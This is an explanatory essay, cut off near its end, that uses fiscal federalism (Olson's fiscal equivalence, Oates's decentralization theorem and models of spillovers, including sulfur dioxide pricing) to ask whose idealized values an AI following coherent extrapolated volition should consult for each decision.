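# Fiscal equivalence, the decentralization theorem and whose idealized values an AI should follow

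## Whose idealized values an AI would serve, and why spillovers might settle it

Fiscal federalism is the branch of economics that studies how a country should divide decisions about taxes and public services among its local, regional and national governments. Two of its best-known ideas concern how large the deciding unit should be. Fiscal equivalence, which Mancur Olson put forward in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* (1969), is the principle that the same people should benefit from a public good, pay for it and decide on it. Wallace Oates's decentralization theorem (1972) gives conditions under which local choice of the level of a public service does at least as well as one uniform level for the whole country. A similar question comes up in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want. One proposal is that a very capable AI should follow people's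 idealized values, meaning what they would want with more knowledge, more reflection and better self-understanding. Whoever builds such an AI has to decide which people's idealized values it should follow.

Suppose a town that floods lies on a river, some way upstream of a city, and is considering a barrier across the valley to hold back storm water and release it slowly. The barrier would keep the town's cellars dry and protect the city from the worst of each flood. The city would neither pay for it nor have to look at it, while the town would lose its view up the valley and some of its grazing land would flood every few winters. A low barrier would be enough for the town, but a high one would be much better for the city.

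The barrier will probably be low if only the townspeople's values count, and higher if the city's residents count too. One could also count everyone in the country, or everyone alive, although most of them will never see the river.

Giving the decision to an AI that follows idealized values would remove some of the trouble, because townspeople who believe the floods are over would reconsider once they had seen the rainfall records. But a well-informed resident may still care more about keeping his unobstructed view than about keeping a stranger's home dry. The AI has to determine whose idealized values to consult before it can say how high the barrier should be.

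### Fred and the two boxes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an early essay on what a superhuman AI should aim at, explains idealized values with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses box A and asks for it, but his helper knows the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for box A his "decision". Fred's "volition" is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was, which is box B. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out that choice from what one knows about Fred and the boxes.

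A helper who knows Fred's volition must still decide what to do about it. He could hand over box B, advise Fred to change his mind, open both boxes and let Fred look, or let Fred make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

The boxes are an easy case because Fred lacks one plain fact. Yudkowsky also imagines that Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. A look inside Fred's mind shows that his real reason is hatred, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become a person who does not hate. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition, since Fred would be horrified by the plan if his hatred faded. Correcting Fred's decision here depends on judging his motives and the kind of person he would like to be, which are far easier to get wrong than the contents of a box.

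Yudkowsky imagined that an AI would do this using a detailed model of each person's mind. The AI would estimate how that person's opinions would change if he learned new facts, thought for a year, or had another fifty years to grow up. Nobody knows how to build this, and the essay describes what Yudkowsky wanted without giving a method for achieving it.

### From one person to everybody

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends the idea from Fred to humanity. In his later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky says roughly that the AI should do what existing humans would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and weigh all the arguments, and understood themselves perfectly. It should do this to whatever extent most of them would then want the same things. He offers CEV as a goal for an extremely advanced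 AI whose builders already know how to give it complicated goals, and thinks it much too hard for a first attempt.

"Coherent" refers to agreement among these idealized people. Strength of feeling matters as well as numbers. In the 2004 essay, a weak and confused preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 percent. Where people would still disagree after reflection, the AI is supposed to leave the matter alone. In Arbital's illustration, nearly everyone might want an AI not to turn them into paperclips (a stock example of an AI disaster) but disagree about the best pizza topping, so the AI should prevent the paperclip disaster and stay out of the choice of topping.

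Recent writers doubt that extrapolation would work. *Position* (2026), which would instead require a minimum of honesty, competence and predictable rules from AI, objects that CEV still defines correctness as what humanity would want, so everything depends on solving the whole problem of extrapolation. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which is about AI that helps people flourish, does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. Both doubts apply whichever people the AI consults, and choosing those people would remain a problem even if the extrapolation went perfectly.

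The set of people whose values the AI idealizes and then counts is the extrapolation base. CEV as Yudkowsky proposed it has a universal base of all living humans, which is the same for every choice. In 2004 he wrote of "humanity's billions as they exist today". Arbital keeps the same base, mainly because the living are a simple and obvious group for people to agree on. The base includes young children and remote tribes that have never heard of AI, but not animals or the dead, unless the idealized living decide to add them. *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online supplement to the book that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2025, still refers to the volition "of all humankind", though it adds that disputes about such details should wait while humanity's survival is in doubt.

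A reader's reply beneath the Arbital article lists several other bases: every creature whose values an AI could plausibly extrapolate, every human who has ever lived, the people who would have existed in future generations, or living people in proportion to their present influence. These differ greatly in whom they include, but each, like Yudkowsky's own, uses a single group for every decision, from the fate of the species to the height of a barrier.

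One of Arbital's everyday examples works differently. Two people ask for juice, and the helper can bring only one kind. He should look for a kind that both would like, or failing that, one that the first person likes and the second does not much mind. He has no reason to consult the neighbors, because only these two people will drink the juice.

### Goods that people have to share

Pizza toppings are an easy case for CEV because each person can have a different one. If idealized people disagree about toppings, the AI can stay out of the matter without causing harm. It can't safely do that with the flood barrier, because the town and the city have to share one height, and the river will flood both if the AI does nothing.

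A public good, such as a weather forecast on the radio, is something that one person can use without leaving less of it for others, and that its provider cannot easily withhold from people who do not pay. A local public good, such as a street lamp, is shared by everyone in an area and by few or no people outside it. A jurisdiction is the area in which a particular government may make decisions and collect taxes, such as a school district or a country.

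A problem arises when the area a public good affects doesn't match the jurisdiction that provides it. In *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, a review of the field, Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024) use "spillover" for the benefits or costs that a community's public goods bring to residents of neighboring jurisdictions. For example, people visit the park in the next town without paying that town's taxes. Spillovers can also do harm, as when a town's waste pollutes a river for people downstream. The term can be extended to any decision, whether or not a government is involved, to mean the benefits or costs that fall on people outside the unit that decides.

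The footprint of a choice is everyone it affects, on both sides of the border, and how much it affects each person. An outdoor concert affects people next door a lot, people three streets away a little and people across town not at all. The barrier's footprint includes the families by the river, the farmer whose field floods, and many people in the city, some of whom may never learn that the barrier exists.

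### How large the deciding group should be

For more than half a century, economists have worked on a problem much like the one about the barrier. They ask which jurisdiction should decide on a given public good, and they find drawbacks to both larger and smaller jurisdictions.

A jurisdiction that is too small leaves out some of the people its decisions affect. Agrawal and colleagues credit Oates with observing that a local government that weighs only local benefits and costs will supply too little of a good whose benefits spill over. The town builds its low barrier and has no reason to build a higher one, because it doesn't count the damage in the city. When a spillover is harmful, the town produces too much of whatever causes it.

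A jurisdiction that is too large has the opposite problem, at least on the standard assumption that a government supplies the same level of a good to everyone under it. *Optimal fiscal federalism*, a paper on the design of federations, describes a choice between central provision, which is inefficiently uniform, and local provision, which causes spillovers across borders. Suppose a national ministry sets one height for flood barriers on every river in the country. A town on high ground then pays for a wall it will never need, and a town that would rather move a few houses uphill than lose its riverbank gets a wall anyway.

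Economists assume uniformity for convenience. Agrawal and colleagues concede that the assumption is not entirely realistic even within one city, where some schools are better than others and the police protect some neighborhoods more effectively. An AI with a good model of every town's values might not need uniformity, which would somewhat weaken the economists' objection to large units.

The benefits of different goods reach different distances, so no single size of jurisdiction can suit them all. *Fiscal federalism and political decision structures* states the basic rule that the area where a policy's benefits fall should match the borders of the government that runs and finances it. Musgrave (1971), in *Economics of Fiscal Federalism*, pointed out that because public services have different spatial patterns, the rule calls for different jurisdictions that overlap. A household would belong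 to one unit for its street lamps, a wider one for its fire station and a still wider one for its river. Countries can create only a limited number of these units, because each one needs officials, elections and a source of revenue.

An AI that already had models of people's values would need none of these to consult a different group about each river. The question connecting the two subjects is therefore whether an AI could choose a new extrapolation base (the group whose values it idealizes) for each decision, drawn from the people that decision affects.

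This is a spillover-sized base. For a street lamp, it might include the residents of one street. For the barrier, it would include the town, the city and the farmer. For a change to the atmosphere, it would include everyone alive, making it the same as the universal base of CEV. The two bases also differ less than one might expect from their sizes, because CEV gives weight to strong preferences. Eight billion people with hardly any view about a barrier would not necessarily outweigh the few who live beside it.

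Some writers on present-day AI already let the situation determine whose values count. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that whose values an AI system should align with depends on the context, and that the people it affects should be included. He means negotiation among actual people and institutions, without idealizing their values. He also argues that the set of values everyone in a group shares shrinks quickly as the group grows, until "the values of humanity" are too vague to guide a machine. If so, a smaller base would give an AI more shared values to act on. The argument applies only partly to CEV, because CEV does not require unanimity and Yudkowsky expects knowledge and reflection to remove some disagreements. People in a small base can also disagree, as the town and the city do about which barrier they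 want.

### Votes, taxes and modelled values

The main difference is that governments count votes and collect taxes, whereas this AI would count its own estimates of people's idealized values, meaning what they would want after learning and reflecting.

The AI could try to model the values of people who don't vote, such as a six-month-old baby in the city or an adult who has never heard of the barrier. It could also take account of how much each person cares, which a simple yes-or-no ballot does not record. Townspeople who must pay taxes for each extra meter of wall have a reason to ask how much wall they want, but someone's modelled preference for a higher wall costs them nothing unless the model also includes the bill. Olson's principle treats those who pay as a separate group from those who benefit and those who decide. For the AI, the payers would already be in the choice's footprint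 because part of its cost falls on them.

People usually vote only where they live, but their idealized values may concern rivers on other continents and the lives of people they will never meet. It is unclear whether caring about a distant barrier is enough to put someone within its footprint.

The losing side in a town referendum can ask for a recount, but a resident who is told that her idealized self wanted the high barrier has no comparable way to check, because that self exists only as an estimate. Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested. He writes that among humans, Fred's refusal after hearing the argument settles the matter, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. He thinks a superhuman AI calls for different precautions.

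## Olson's principle of fiscal equivalence

Mancur Olson was an American economist who studied why groups often fail to provide things that would benefit all their members. He set out fiscal equivalence in an article in the *American Economic Review*, where he compared the people who benefit from a public good with the members of the unit that provides it. A unit can be a town, a county, a country or any other body that can decide on a good and tax its members to pay for it.

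A collective good may reach people outside the unit that provides it, who then benefit without paying or having a say. It may reach only some of the unit's members, so that others pay for something they never use. Or it may reach all the members and nobody else. Fiscal equivalence requires this third case, the only one in which the same people benefit, pay and decide.

The match matters because a unit tends to weigh what its own members would gain against what they would pay. If everyone who gains or pays is a member, the unit weighs all the benefits against all the costs. The members can then share the bill for a project in a way that leaves all of them better off if and only if its total benefits exceed its total costs.

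### Goods that reach beyond the unit

Suppose the flood barrier costs $100 million and is worth $60 million to the town and $50 million to the city downstream. The town refuses to build it because the cost exceeds the town's own benefit, although the two communities together would gain $110 million, which is $10 million more than the cost.

The town would build the barrier only if it cost less than 60, but the two communities together would gain from any barrier that cost less than 110. The town therefore turns down every barrier that costs between 60 and 110. A river authority that covered both places could build the barrier for 100 and charge the town 55 and the city 45, leaving each 5 better off.

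The town can also do too much. Suppose it instead raises embankments along its stretch of the river, which push floodwater down the valley. The embankments are worth 120 to the town and cost it 100, but they do 50 of damage in the city. The town gains 20 by building them, but the two communities together lose 30.

The same problem affects how much of a good a unit provides. Suppose each meter of barrier costs 25. The first meter is worth 50 to the town, the second 35 and the third 20, so the town stops at two meters. The third meter would also be worth 20 to the city, so its total value of 40 exceeds its cost. If a fourth meter is worth only 10 to each community, the best height for the two together is three meters.

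Breton and Scott, in *The economic constitution of federal states* (1978), a book on how federations assign powers to their governments, give the general condition. A unit should keep adding to a public good until the value of a little more of it, summed over all the members, equals the cost of that addition. For a barrier of height *h*, this means

Σ *v*ᵢ(*h*) = *c*(*h*),

where *v*ᵢ(*h*) is what a little more height is worth to person *i* and *c*(*h*) is what it costs. The town adds up the values of the townspeople only. The best height for everyone comes from adding up the values of all the people the barrier affects, and the two sums agree when the unit includes all of them.

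Breton and Scott call the number of people a good reaches its span. In one of their examples, two neighboring jurisdictions have 110 and 140 residents. The larger one provides a good with a span of 150, so ten people across the border enjoy it too. Measuring this spillover would require knowing how much those ten people value the good. Moving the border to include them in the larger jurisdiction would eliminate the spillover.

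Olson pointed to military alliances as evidence that this problem occurs in practice. He and Richard Zeckhauser had examined them in *Economic theory of alliances* (1966). One ally's army also deters attacks on the others, so a country that considers only its own safety will spend less on defense than is best for the alliance.

### Goods that reach only part of the unit

A unit can also have so many members that it turns down a worthwhile project. Suppose a town of 100 residents considers a footbridge that only 30 of them would use. The bridge would cost $10,000, split equally, so each resident would pay $100. Each of the 30 users would gain $400, for a total of $12,000.

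The bridge is worth 20 more than it costs. But the 70 residents who would never use it would each lose 1, so they vote it down 70 to 30. The 30 users would have gained 3 each, or 90 in total, which is more than the 70 the others would have lost.

Majorities can also approve projects that cost more than they are worth. If 60 residents would use a different bridge and each would gain 1.5, the total benefit is 90 and the cost is still 100. Each user pays 1 and comes out 0.5 ahead, so the bridge passes by 60 to 40 even though the town loses 10. Both votes go wrong because people who get nothing from the bridge have to help pay for it.

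If the 30 users decided on their own bridge while the whole town still paid, they would approve it, but they would also approve a much worse one. A bridge worth only 2 to each user would have a total benefit of 60 and cost 100, but each user would pay only 1 and so gain 1. The table shows the outcome for both bridges under different arrangements.

| Who votes | Who pays the cost of 100 | Bridge worth 120 | Bridge worth 60 |
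|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 residents | All 100, at 1 each | Rejected | Rejected |
| The 30 users | All 100, at 1 each | Approved | Approved |
| The 30 users | The 30 users, at 3.33 each | Approved | Rejected |

Only the last arrangement, which meets Olson's principle, gets both decisions right. The users form their own unit, pay for the bridge themselves and build it only if it is worth more to them than it costs.

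### The difference from the benefit principle

Fiscal equivalence is easy to confuse with the benefit principle of taxation, under which people pay for public services according to how much they benefit. The benefit principle concerns only who pays. If a national ministry decided to build the footbridge and charged the 30 users for it, it would follow the benefit principle, but the users would have no more say in the decision than anyone else in the country.

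Economists often express the benefit principle through Lindahl prices, named after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl. As Breton and Scott define them, each person has a separate tax rate for each public good, equal to what a little more of that good is worth to them, measured in some ordinary good. A family by the river would pay a higher rate for the barrier than a family on the hill. Rates can also be negative, so the farmer whose field floods would receive money.

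If each person paid for a project in exact proportion to their benefit from it, it would hardly matter who decided. Everyone who benefited from a worthwhile project would gain and nobody would lose, so any group of voters would have reason to approve it, or at least no reason to object.

Having a share in the decision matters a great deal when the bill is fixed in advance. Suppose the city has agreed to pay 45 toward the barrier across the valley and the town 55, but the town alone chooses the design. For the same total cost of 100, the town could instead build a wall around itself, which would be worth 90 to the town and nothing to the city. The town chooses the wall because it would gain 35 from it, after paying its share, and only 5 from the barrier. The two communities have then spent 100 on something worth 90. The city has paid 45 and received nothing, and it would have refused the wall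 if it had had a share in the decision.

The distinction also applies to an AI that acts on people's idealized values. Choosing whose values to count determines who decides, but not who pays. An AI that counted the values of both the town and the city might build the barrier because it is worth 110 to them together and costs 100. If the AI then left the whole bill with the town, the town would pay 100 for something worth 60 to it, and would be 40 worse off even though its values had been counted. To satisfy Olson's principle in full, the AI would also have to divide the cost between the town and the city.

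### Why Olson wanted many units

Musgrave notes that benefits sometimes cross borders only because governments have drawn the borders badly. Redrawing them could fix that, but no single set of borders can suit street lamps, fire stations and rivers at once.

Olson concluded that each public good with its own boundary needs its own unit. The river would need a large unit and the lamp a small one, even if the same people belong to both, so his argument is not a general case for either centralization or decentralization.

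Breton had earlier called this kind of arrangement a "perfect mapping" of responsibilities onto governments, and Oates later called it "perfect correspondence". Interest in overlapping units revived as the European Community prepared its single market. Casella and Frey (1992), in *Federalism and clubs*, worked toward an economic theory of such units while open borders were making it harder for any country to set its taxes alone.

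Breton and Scott argue that a group can decide how much of a service it wants without producing the service itself. This answers a common objection to small units, that they can't afford large facilities. A town of 5,000 might pay far more per household to run its own sewage works than a city of a million would, but ten towns can each choose how thoroughly to treat their sewage and buy the treatment from one large plant. The towns therefore don't need to share a government just to get the economies of scale of a shared plant.

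### What each extra unit costs

Even if ten towns can share a sewage plant, somebody has to run each town and negotiate the contract. Tullock (1969), in *Federalism*, published the same year as Olson's article, asked how many governments are worth having. Breton and Scott credit him with suggesting that the cost of setting up and operating governments limits their number.

Breton and Scott extend this idea to four kinds of "organizational costs". Governments spend money on administration and on coordinating with one another. Citizens spend time and money on telling governments what they want, which they call signalling, and sometimes on moving to a place whose policies suit them better. Signalling includes finding out what one's neighbors think, persuading them and organizing to approach elected officials together.

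An example in the book shows how these costs can justify leaving a spillover in place. The good always reaches exactly 100 people, so the ideal arrangement would divide the population into groups of 100. One government covers two complete groups and 65 members of a third, or 265 people in all. It provides the first group with 75 units of the good and the second with 200, which is what each group wants. The 100 members of the third group would together want 150 units, but the government counts only the 65 inside its border and provides 60. The other 35 use those 60 units without paying.

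The government could extend its border to take in the 35, but Breton and Scott assume that the extra cost of administering a larger jurisdiction would outweigh the gain from removing more of the spillover, so the border stays where it is. To bring the third group up to the amount it wants, somebody would have to collect money from those 35 people and pass it to the 65 across the border, as a very precise grant between jurisdictions.

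The same reasoning applies to the number of units in a country. A new unit that would remove spillovers worth 12 a year and cost 10 a year to run is worth creating. If the next one would remove spillovers worth 7 and also cost 10, the country should not create it. The best number of units is usually smaller than the number that would remove every spillover, so a typical unit will provide several goods whose footprints don't quite match.

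Breton and Scott point out that the gains from adding units may not shrink steadily, because a new border may happen to bring in people who care little about a good before it brings in people who care a lot. The total gain can rise, dip and rise again. A country might then do equally well with a few large units or many small ones, and the choice would depend on how it wanted to distribute the benefits.

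The cost to citizens is harder to see in a government's budget, but it can change what the government decides. In Breton and Scott's model, people put effort into politics only as long as it benefits them at least as much as other uses of their time and money. In the footbridge example, each non-user stood to lose 1, or $100. If studying the plans and attending the hearings cost a resident $150 worth of time, a non-user would stay at home even if her presence were certain to stop the bridge. A user who stood to gain $300 would attend.

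That would produce the right result for the bridge worth 120, but it could produce the wrong one for a bridge worth 3 to each of the 30 users, which would bring benefits of 90 at a cost of 100. Each user would still gain $200 after tax and so have a reason to attend, while the others would still stay at home. Having more units means more of these meetings, and so more decisions that residents leave to whoever has most to gain.

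Boffa, Piolatto and Ponzetto show how differences in how closely voters watch politicians can favor larger governments. They observe that separate local governments often do badly even when their residents want similar things. In their model, some voters are better than others at noticing when politicians use public money for their own benefit. A larger share of informed voters reduces this waste, but each increase helps less than the one before. Closer scrutiny also makes office less attractive, so politicians have less reason to behave well to keep it.

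A made-up formula shows why this favors joining governments together. Suppose officials waste (1 − *s*)² million dollars a year for each town they govern, where *s* is the share of voters who are well informed. A town where 10 percent are informed loses $810,000, and a town of the same size where 90 percent are informed loses $10,000, for a total of $820,000. If the two towns share a government, half of its voters are informed, and it wastes $250,000 for each town, or $500,000 in total. The well-informed town loses $240,000 more than before, but its informed voters save the other town $560,000.

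Another objection, separate from the cost of offices and salaries, is that Olson's principle groups the people a good affects without regard to whether they can monitor the officials who provide it. A small unit made up of exactly those people may still serve them worse than a larger unit with better-informed voters.

### Whether one government could do it all

Breton and Scott also make a more basic criticism of fiscal equivalence. Suppose governments could learn everyone's preferences and coordinate without effort, and could charge everyone the correct Lindahl price. Olson's many units would then make very good decisions, but so would a single government. It would know that the barrier was worth 60 to the town and 50 to the city, build it and charge each the right amount. It would do the same for the footbridge.

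In such a world, they argue, the number of jurisdictions is indeterminate. There could be one for each public good, one for the whole country, or any number in between, with the same results. They credit J. C. Weldon with seeing this in 1966, three years before Olson's article, in a reply to Breton's own earlier theory. Weldon concluded that under these assumptions a perfect mapping amounts to complete centralization.

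Adding the cost of administration doesn't restore the case for many units. If running a government is expensive but preferences are still known, a country can save money by having only one government. Breton and Scott conclude that spillovers alone cannot explain why countries have several levels of government. One also has to assume that governments don't know what people want, that taxes don't match benefits exactly, and that correcting either problem takes effort.

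Real governments are in that position, and they rely on votes that can leave large minorities dissatisfied. Breton and Scott repeat an example by the political scientist J. Roland Pennock. Out of 100 citizens, 60 want policy A and 40 want policy B, so a single government that follows the majority disappoints 40 people. If the citizens are instead divided into two units of 50, one unit might have 30 people who want B and 20 who want A, and the other 40 who want A and 10 who want B. Each unit follows its own majority, and only 30 people are disappointed. A government that knew everyone's preferences and could treat each person separately would not need the border between the two units.

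An AI with accurate models of everyone's idealized values would be much more like Breton and Scott's all-knowing government than a town council. Suppose it decided on the barrier by adding up what the barrier would be worth to each person and comparing the total with the cost. The town would add 60 to the total, the city would add 50, and people the barrier didn't affect would add zero. A universal base of all living humans would then give the same answer as a base of only the town, the city and the farmer, unless distant people also had views about the barrier and the AI counted those views.

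The boundary would matter if the AI counted the people for and against the barrier, as a referendum does, or if it made small errors. If it overestimated the harm to each of eight billion people by an average of a fifth of a cent, the errors would total $16 million. That exceeds the barrier's net benefit of $10 million, so the AI would wrongly reject the barrier. Consulting only those in the river valley would avoid this error, because the AI would not be adding up billions of tiny estimates that should all have been zero. But it would then have to correctly identify who is affected. If it overlooked the city, it would make the same mistake as the town and leave the barrier unbuilt.

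## Oates's decentralization theorem and the cost of spillovers

Olson asked which people should belong to the unit that decides on a public good. In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), Wallace Oates took the borders of the units as given and asked whether a country does better when each local government chooses its own level of a service or when the national government chooses one level for everybody.

His answer, the decentralization theorem, is that total welfare under local choice is at least as high as under any single national level, and usually higher. It rests on four premises, which street lighting can illustrate:

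- There are no spillovers, so each district's lighting matters only to its own residents.
- Lighting costs the same whether the local or the national government provides it.
- The national government gives every district the same level, which is uniform provision.
- Each local government chooses the level that is best for its residents taken together.

### The proof

Let *S*ᵢ(*g*) be the surplus in district *i* when it has level *g* of the good. The surplus is what the good is worth to all the district's residents together, minus what it costs. Let *ĝ*ᵢ be the level that makes this surplus as large as possible, and let *u* be any uniform level the national government might choose. By the definition of *ĝ*ᵢ,

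*S*ᵢ(*ĝ*ᵢ) ≥ *S*ᵢ(*u*)

in every district. Adding up the districts gives

Σ *S*ᵢ(*ĝ*ᵢ) ≥ Σ *S*ᵢ(*u*).

The left side is the total surplus under local choice, and the right side is the total surplus under uniform provision. The two are equal only if *u* is the best level for every district.

Once the national government has to treat all districts alike, the theorem follows almost immediately. Each district could have picked *u* for itself, so having other options can't leave it worse off. The result depends heavily on the premises. If lighting spilled over, a district's surplus would also depend on its neighbors' levels, and a district that chose the best level for itself might leave its neighbors worse off. If the national government could buy lamps more cheaply, the surplus on the right side would be larger and might exceed the left.

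The more districts differ, the more they gain from local choice. For example, three towns might lie on separate rivers, so that no town's flood barrier affects another. Their ideal barrier heights are 2, 4 and 6 meters, and each town loses $5 million times the square of the distance, in meters, between its barrier and its ideal. The best single height is 4 meters, which costs two of the towns $20 million each, or $40 million in total. If the ideal heights were 3, 4 and 5 meters instead, the differences between the towns would be half as large and the total loss would fall by three quarters, to $10 million.

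Under a uniform level of provision, residents who want more miss units they would have valued above their cost, and residents who want less pay for units worth less to them than the tax. When demand curves are straight lines with the same slope, each resident's loss grows with the square of the distance between the uniform level and the level they want. The total loss is then smallest when the uniform level is the average of what all the residents want. Shani and Reingewertz work through this case in *On the optimal allocation of responsibilities among national and subnational governments*, in an appendix based on Oates's book.

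### Why a national government might treat every district alike

Oates knew how much his theorem depended on the assumption of uniform provision. According to Shani and Reingewertz, he wrote in the same book that if a national government knew local tastes, it could give every district its efficient level of public goods. He added that this would amount to decentralization in economic terms.

Thirty years later, Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, gave two reasons for thinking that a national government is unlikely to tailor its provision to each place. A national agency has trouble finding out what people in each place want and what it would cost to provide, whereas local governments already know more about both. Even a well-informed national government would face political pressure for equal treatment, which makes it hard to offer more in one area than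 in another. Several economists have since dropped the premise that national provision must be uniform.

An AI that modeled people's values accurately would avoid the first problem but perhaps not the second, because people might still want every town to have the same service after thinking it over.

### Whether local governments choose well

The premise that local governments choose efficiently can also be false. Towns and regions compete for businesses, and a government that fears losing them may keep its taxes, and therefore its services, too low. Uniform provision avoids this problem if businesses can't escape a national tax by moving to another town. Agrawal and colleagues describe examples by co-author Jan Brueckner in which decentralization is still worthwhile if communities' tastes differ enough or if little capital leaves when taxes rise.

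Oates doubted that this competition does much damage. He knew of only one study that estimated the likely loss, a simulation by Ian Parry (2001) in which regional governments tax mobile capital. The loss was typically about 3 cents per dollar of revenue, and it became a gain when Parry assumed that officials tend to spend too much. Oates also pointed to the 1980s, when the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities to the American states. The few studies of that period found no decline in pollution control spending or environmental quality.

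This evidence concerns competition for business. It doesn't establish that local governments weigh their own residents' benefits and costs correctly.

### Two districts with a spillover

Finding out when spillovers outweigh the advantage of local choice requires a model that includes both. Agrawal and colleagues recommend one by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate for its clear answer. It has two districts with equal populations. Every resident has an income *y*, and each district has its own public good, such as a park. A unit of either good costs *p* per resident of a district.

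A resident's utility, or well-being, is

(1 − λ) ln *x* + λ[(1 − κ) ln *g*(own) + κ ln *g*(other)],

where *x* is the money she has left after tax, *g*(own) is the level of the good in her district and *g*(other) is the level next door. The natural logarithm, ln, means that each doubling of a quantity adds the same amount to her utility. Her valuation λ is the weight she puts on public goods compared with private spending.

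The parameter κ measures the spillover. At κ = 0 a resident cares only about her own district's park, and at κ = 1/2 she cares equally about both. If κ = 0.2, 20 percent of her interest in parks is in the one next door. The average valuations in the two districts are *m*₁ and *m*₂.

Under local choice, each district maximizes its own residents' average utility and pays for its own park. It enlarges the park until the utility lost by taking a little more tax equals the utility its residents gain from a little more park:

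(1 − *m*ᵢ)*p* / (*y* − *pg*ᵢ) = *m*ᵢ(1 − κ) / *g*ᵢ.

Solving for *g*ᵢ gives

*g*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ(1 − κ)*y* / [(1 − *m*ᵢκ)*p*].

This level falls as κ rises, because the district ignores the growing share of its park's value that goes to the neighbors.

Under uniform provision, the national government maximizes average utility in the whole country, taxes everyone equally and gives both districts

*g* = (*m*₁ + *m*₂)*y* / 2*p*.

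Since both parks are the same size, it makes no difference to a resident how her interest is divided between them, so the spillover no longer matters.

Besley and Coate compare total welfare, the sum of the two districts' average utilities. If the two average valuations are equal, the two systems tie when there is no spillover (κ = 0), and uniform provision is better with any spillover. If the averages differ, local choice is better at κ = 0 and either stays better for every κ or loses its advantage above some critical value.

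Suppose income and price are both 1, *m*₁ = 0.2 and *m*₂ = 0.4. Uniform provision gives both districts a level of 0.3, and total welfare is about −1.222 whatever the spillover. (The figures are negative because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so a figure closer to zero is better.)

| Spillover κ | Local level, district 1 | Local level, district 2 | Welfare, local choice | Welfare, uniform provision |
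|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.400 | −1.173 | −1.222 |
| 0.1 | 0.184 | 0.375 | −1.190 | −1.222 |
| 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.348 | −1.213 | −1.222 |
| 0.3 | 0.149 | 0.318 | −1.243 | −1.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.250 | −1.342 | −1.222 |

Local choice is better than uniform provision up to a spillover of about κ = 0.23. With no spillover, moving from uniform provision to local choice is worth as much as raising everyone's income by about 2.4 percent. Moving from local choice to uniform provision is worth about 1.1 percent of income at κ = 0.3 and about 6 percent at κ = 0.5.

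The spillover at which local choice loses its advantage depends on how different the districts are. With average valuations of 0.25 and 0.35, the uniform level and its welfare stay the same, but this critical spillover is about 0.16.

These results complicate Olson's principle. Whenever κ is above zero, people in both districts benefit from both parks, so under fiscal equivalence they would decide on the parks together. But if deciding together meant having two identical parks, they would do better at κ = 0.1 to decide separately and accept the spillover. The same applies to an AI choosing whose idealized values to consult. Including people whom a choice affects only slightly is clearly an improvement if the AI can still treat each place differently. If including them leads to a uniform result, the AI may do better to leave them out.

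### People who disagree but live side by side

The averages *m*₁ and *m*₂ don't show disagreement within each district. Suppose that half the residents of each district have a valuation of 0.2 and half have one of 0.4. People in the country disagree as much as before, but the disagreement is now within districts rather than between them. Both averages are 0.3, so local choice has no advantage over uniform provision, even without a spillover.

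Local choice therefore helps most when people with similar tastes live near each other. Charles Tiebout suggested in 1956 that people would sort themselves this way by moving to communities whose services suit them. The evidence that Agrawal and colleagues collect is mixed. In metropolitan areas with more school districts, incomes vary less within each district, as one would expect if people sort themselves. But Rhode and Strumpf found in 2003 that communities had grown more alike over time in their taxes, spending and kinds of residents.

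### Sulfur dioxide from American power plants

In the model, either system can be better, so we have to measure spillovers and local differences to know which one suits a particular good. *Heterogeneous Harm vs. Spatial Spillovers* (Banzhaf and Chupp, 2010) does this for sulfur dioxide, a gas that comes largely from burning coal and forms fine particles that harm people far downwind.

They needed to know what it would cost each state to cut its emissions and what the cuts would be worth. To estimate the costs, they used a simulation of the American electricity market and recorded how much each state's power plants cut their emissions under taxes of $500 to $6,500 per ton of sulfur dioxide.

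They calculated the benefits with another model, which tracks pollution from each state to every other, estimates the deaths and illnesses it causes, and puts a money value on them. Deaths account for most of the harm. The model uses a value of $2.32 million in 2000 dollars for each death prevented, less than half the figure the US Environmental Protection Agency used.

Banzhaf and Chupp then compared three ways of pricing emissions in 45 states. The reference policy gives each state its own price, equal to the harm a ton of its emissions does nationwide. Under state policies, each state counts only the harm within its borders. The uniform policy sets the best single price for the country.

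| Policy | Price per ton | Net benefit | Share of the reference benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | $1,091 to $6,199 | $59.7 billion | none |
| State policies | $19 to $4,975 | $40.9 billion | 31.5% |
| Uniform | $3,912 | $59.6 billion | 0.2% |

Spillovers are large here. On average, only 16 percent of the benefit of cutting a ton of emissions stays in the state that makes the cut. California keeps 80 percent, because it is big and has few people downwind, and would cut almost exactly the right amount without outside pressure. The ten states that keep the least, mostly thinly populated ones in the West and Midwest, average about 3 percent. Kansas, Wyoming and the two Dakotas would make less than 2 percent of the cuts that would be best for the country.

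A single price causes a loss about 165 times smaller than the states' own prices do, even though a ton of emissions from California does 5.7 times as much harm as a ton from Maine. The single price differs from the right price by $1,092 on average, while the states' own prices are $2,592 too low on average. Errors a little under half as large can't by themselves explain so much smaller a loss.

The rest of the explanation lies in the cost of cutting emissions. The loss from a wrong price in one state is approximately

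½ × (extra tons cut per extra dollar of price) × (error in the price)².

Suppose a state's price is $1,000 too low. The error costs about $50 million if each extra dollar would lead the state's power plants to cut another 100 tons, but $2.5 million if each dollar would lead them to cut only another 5.

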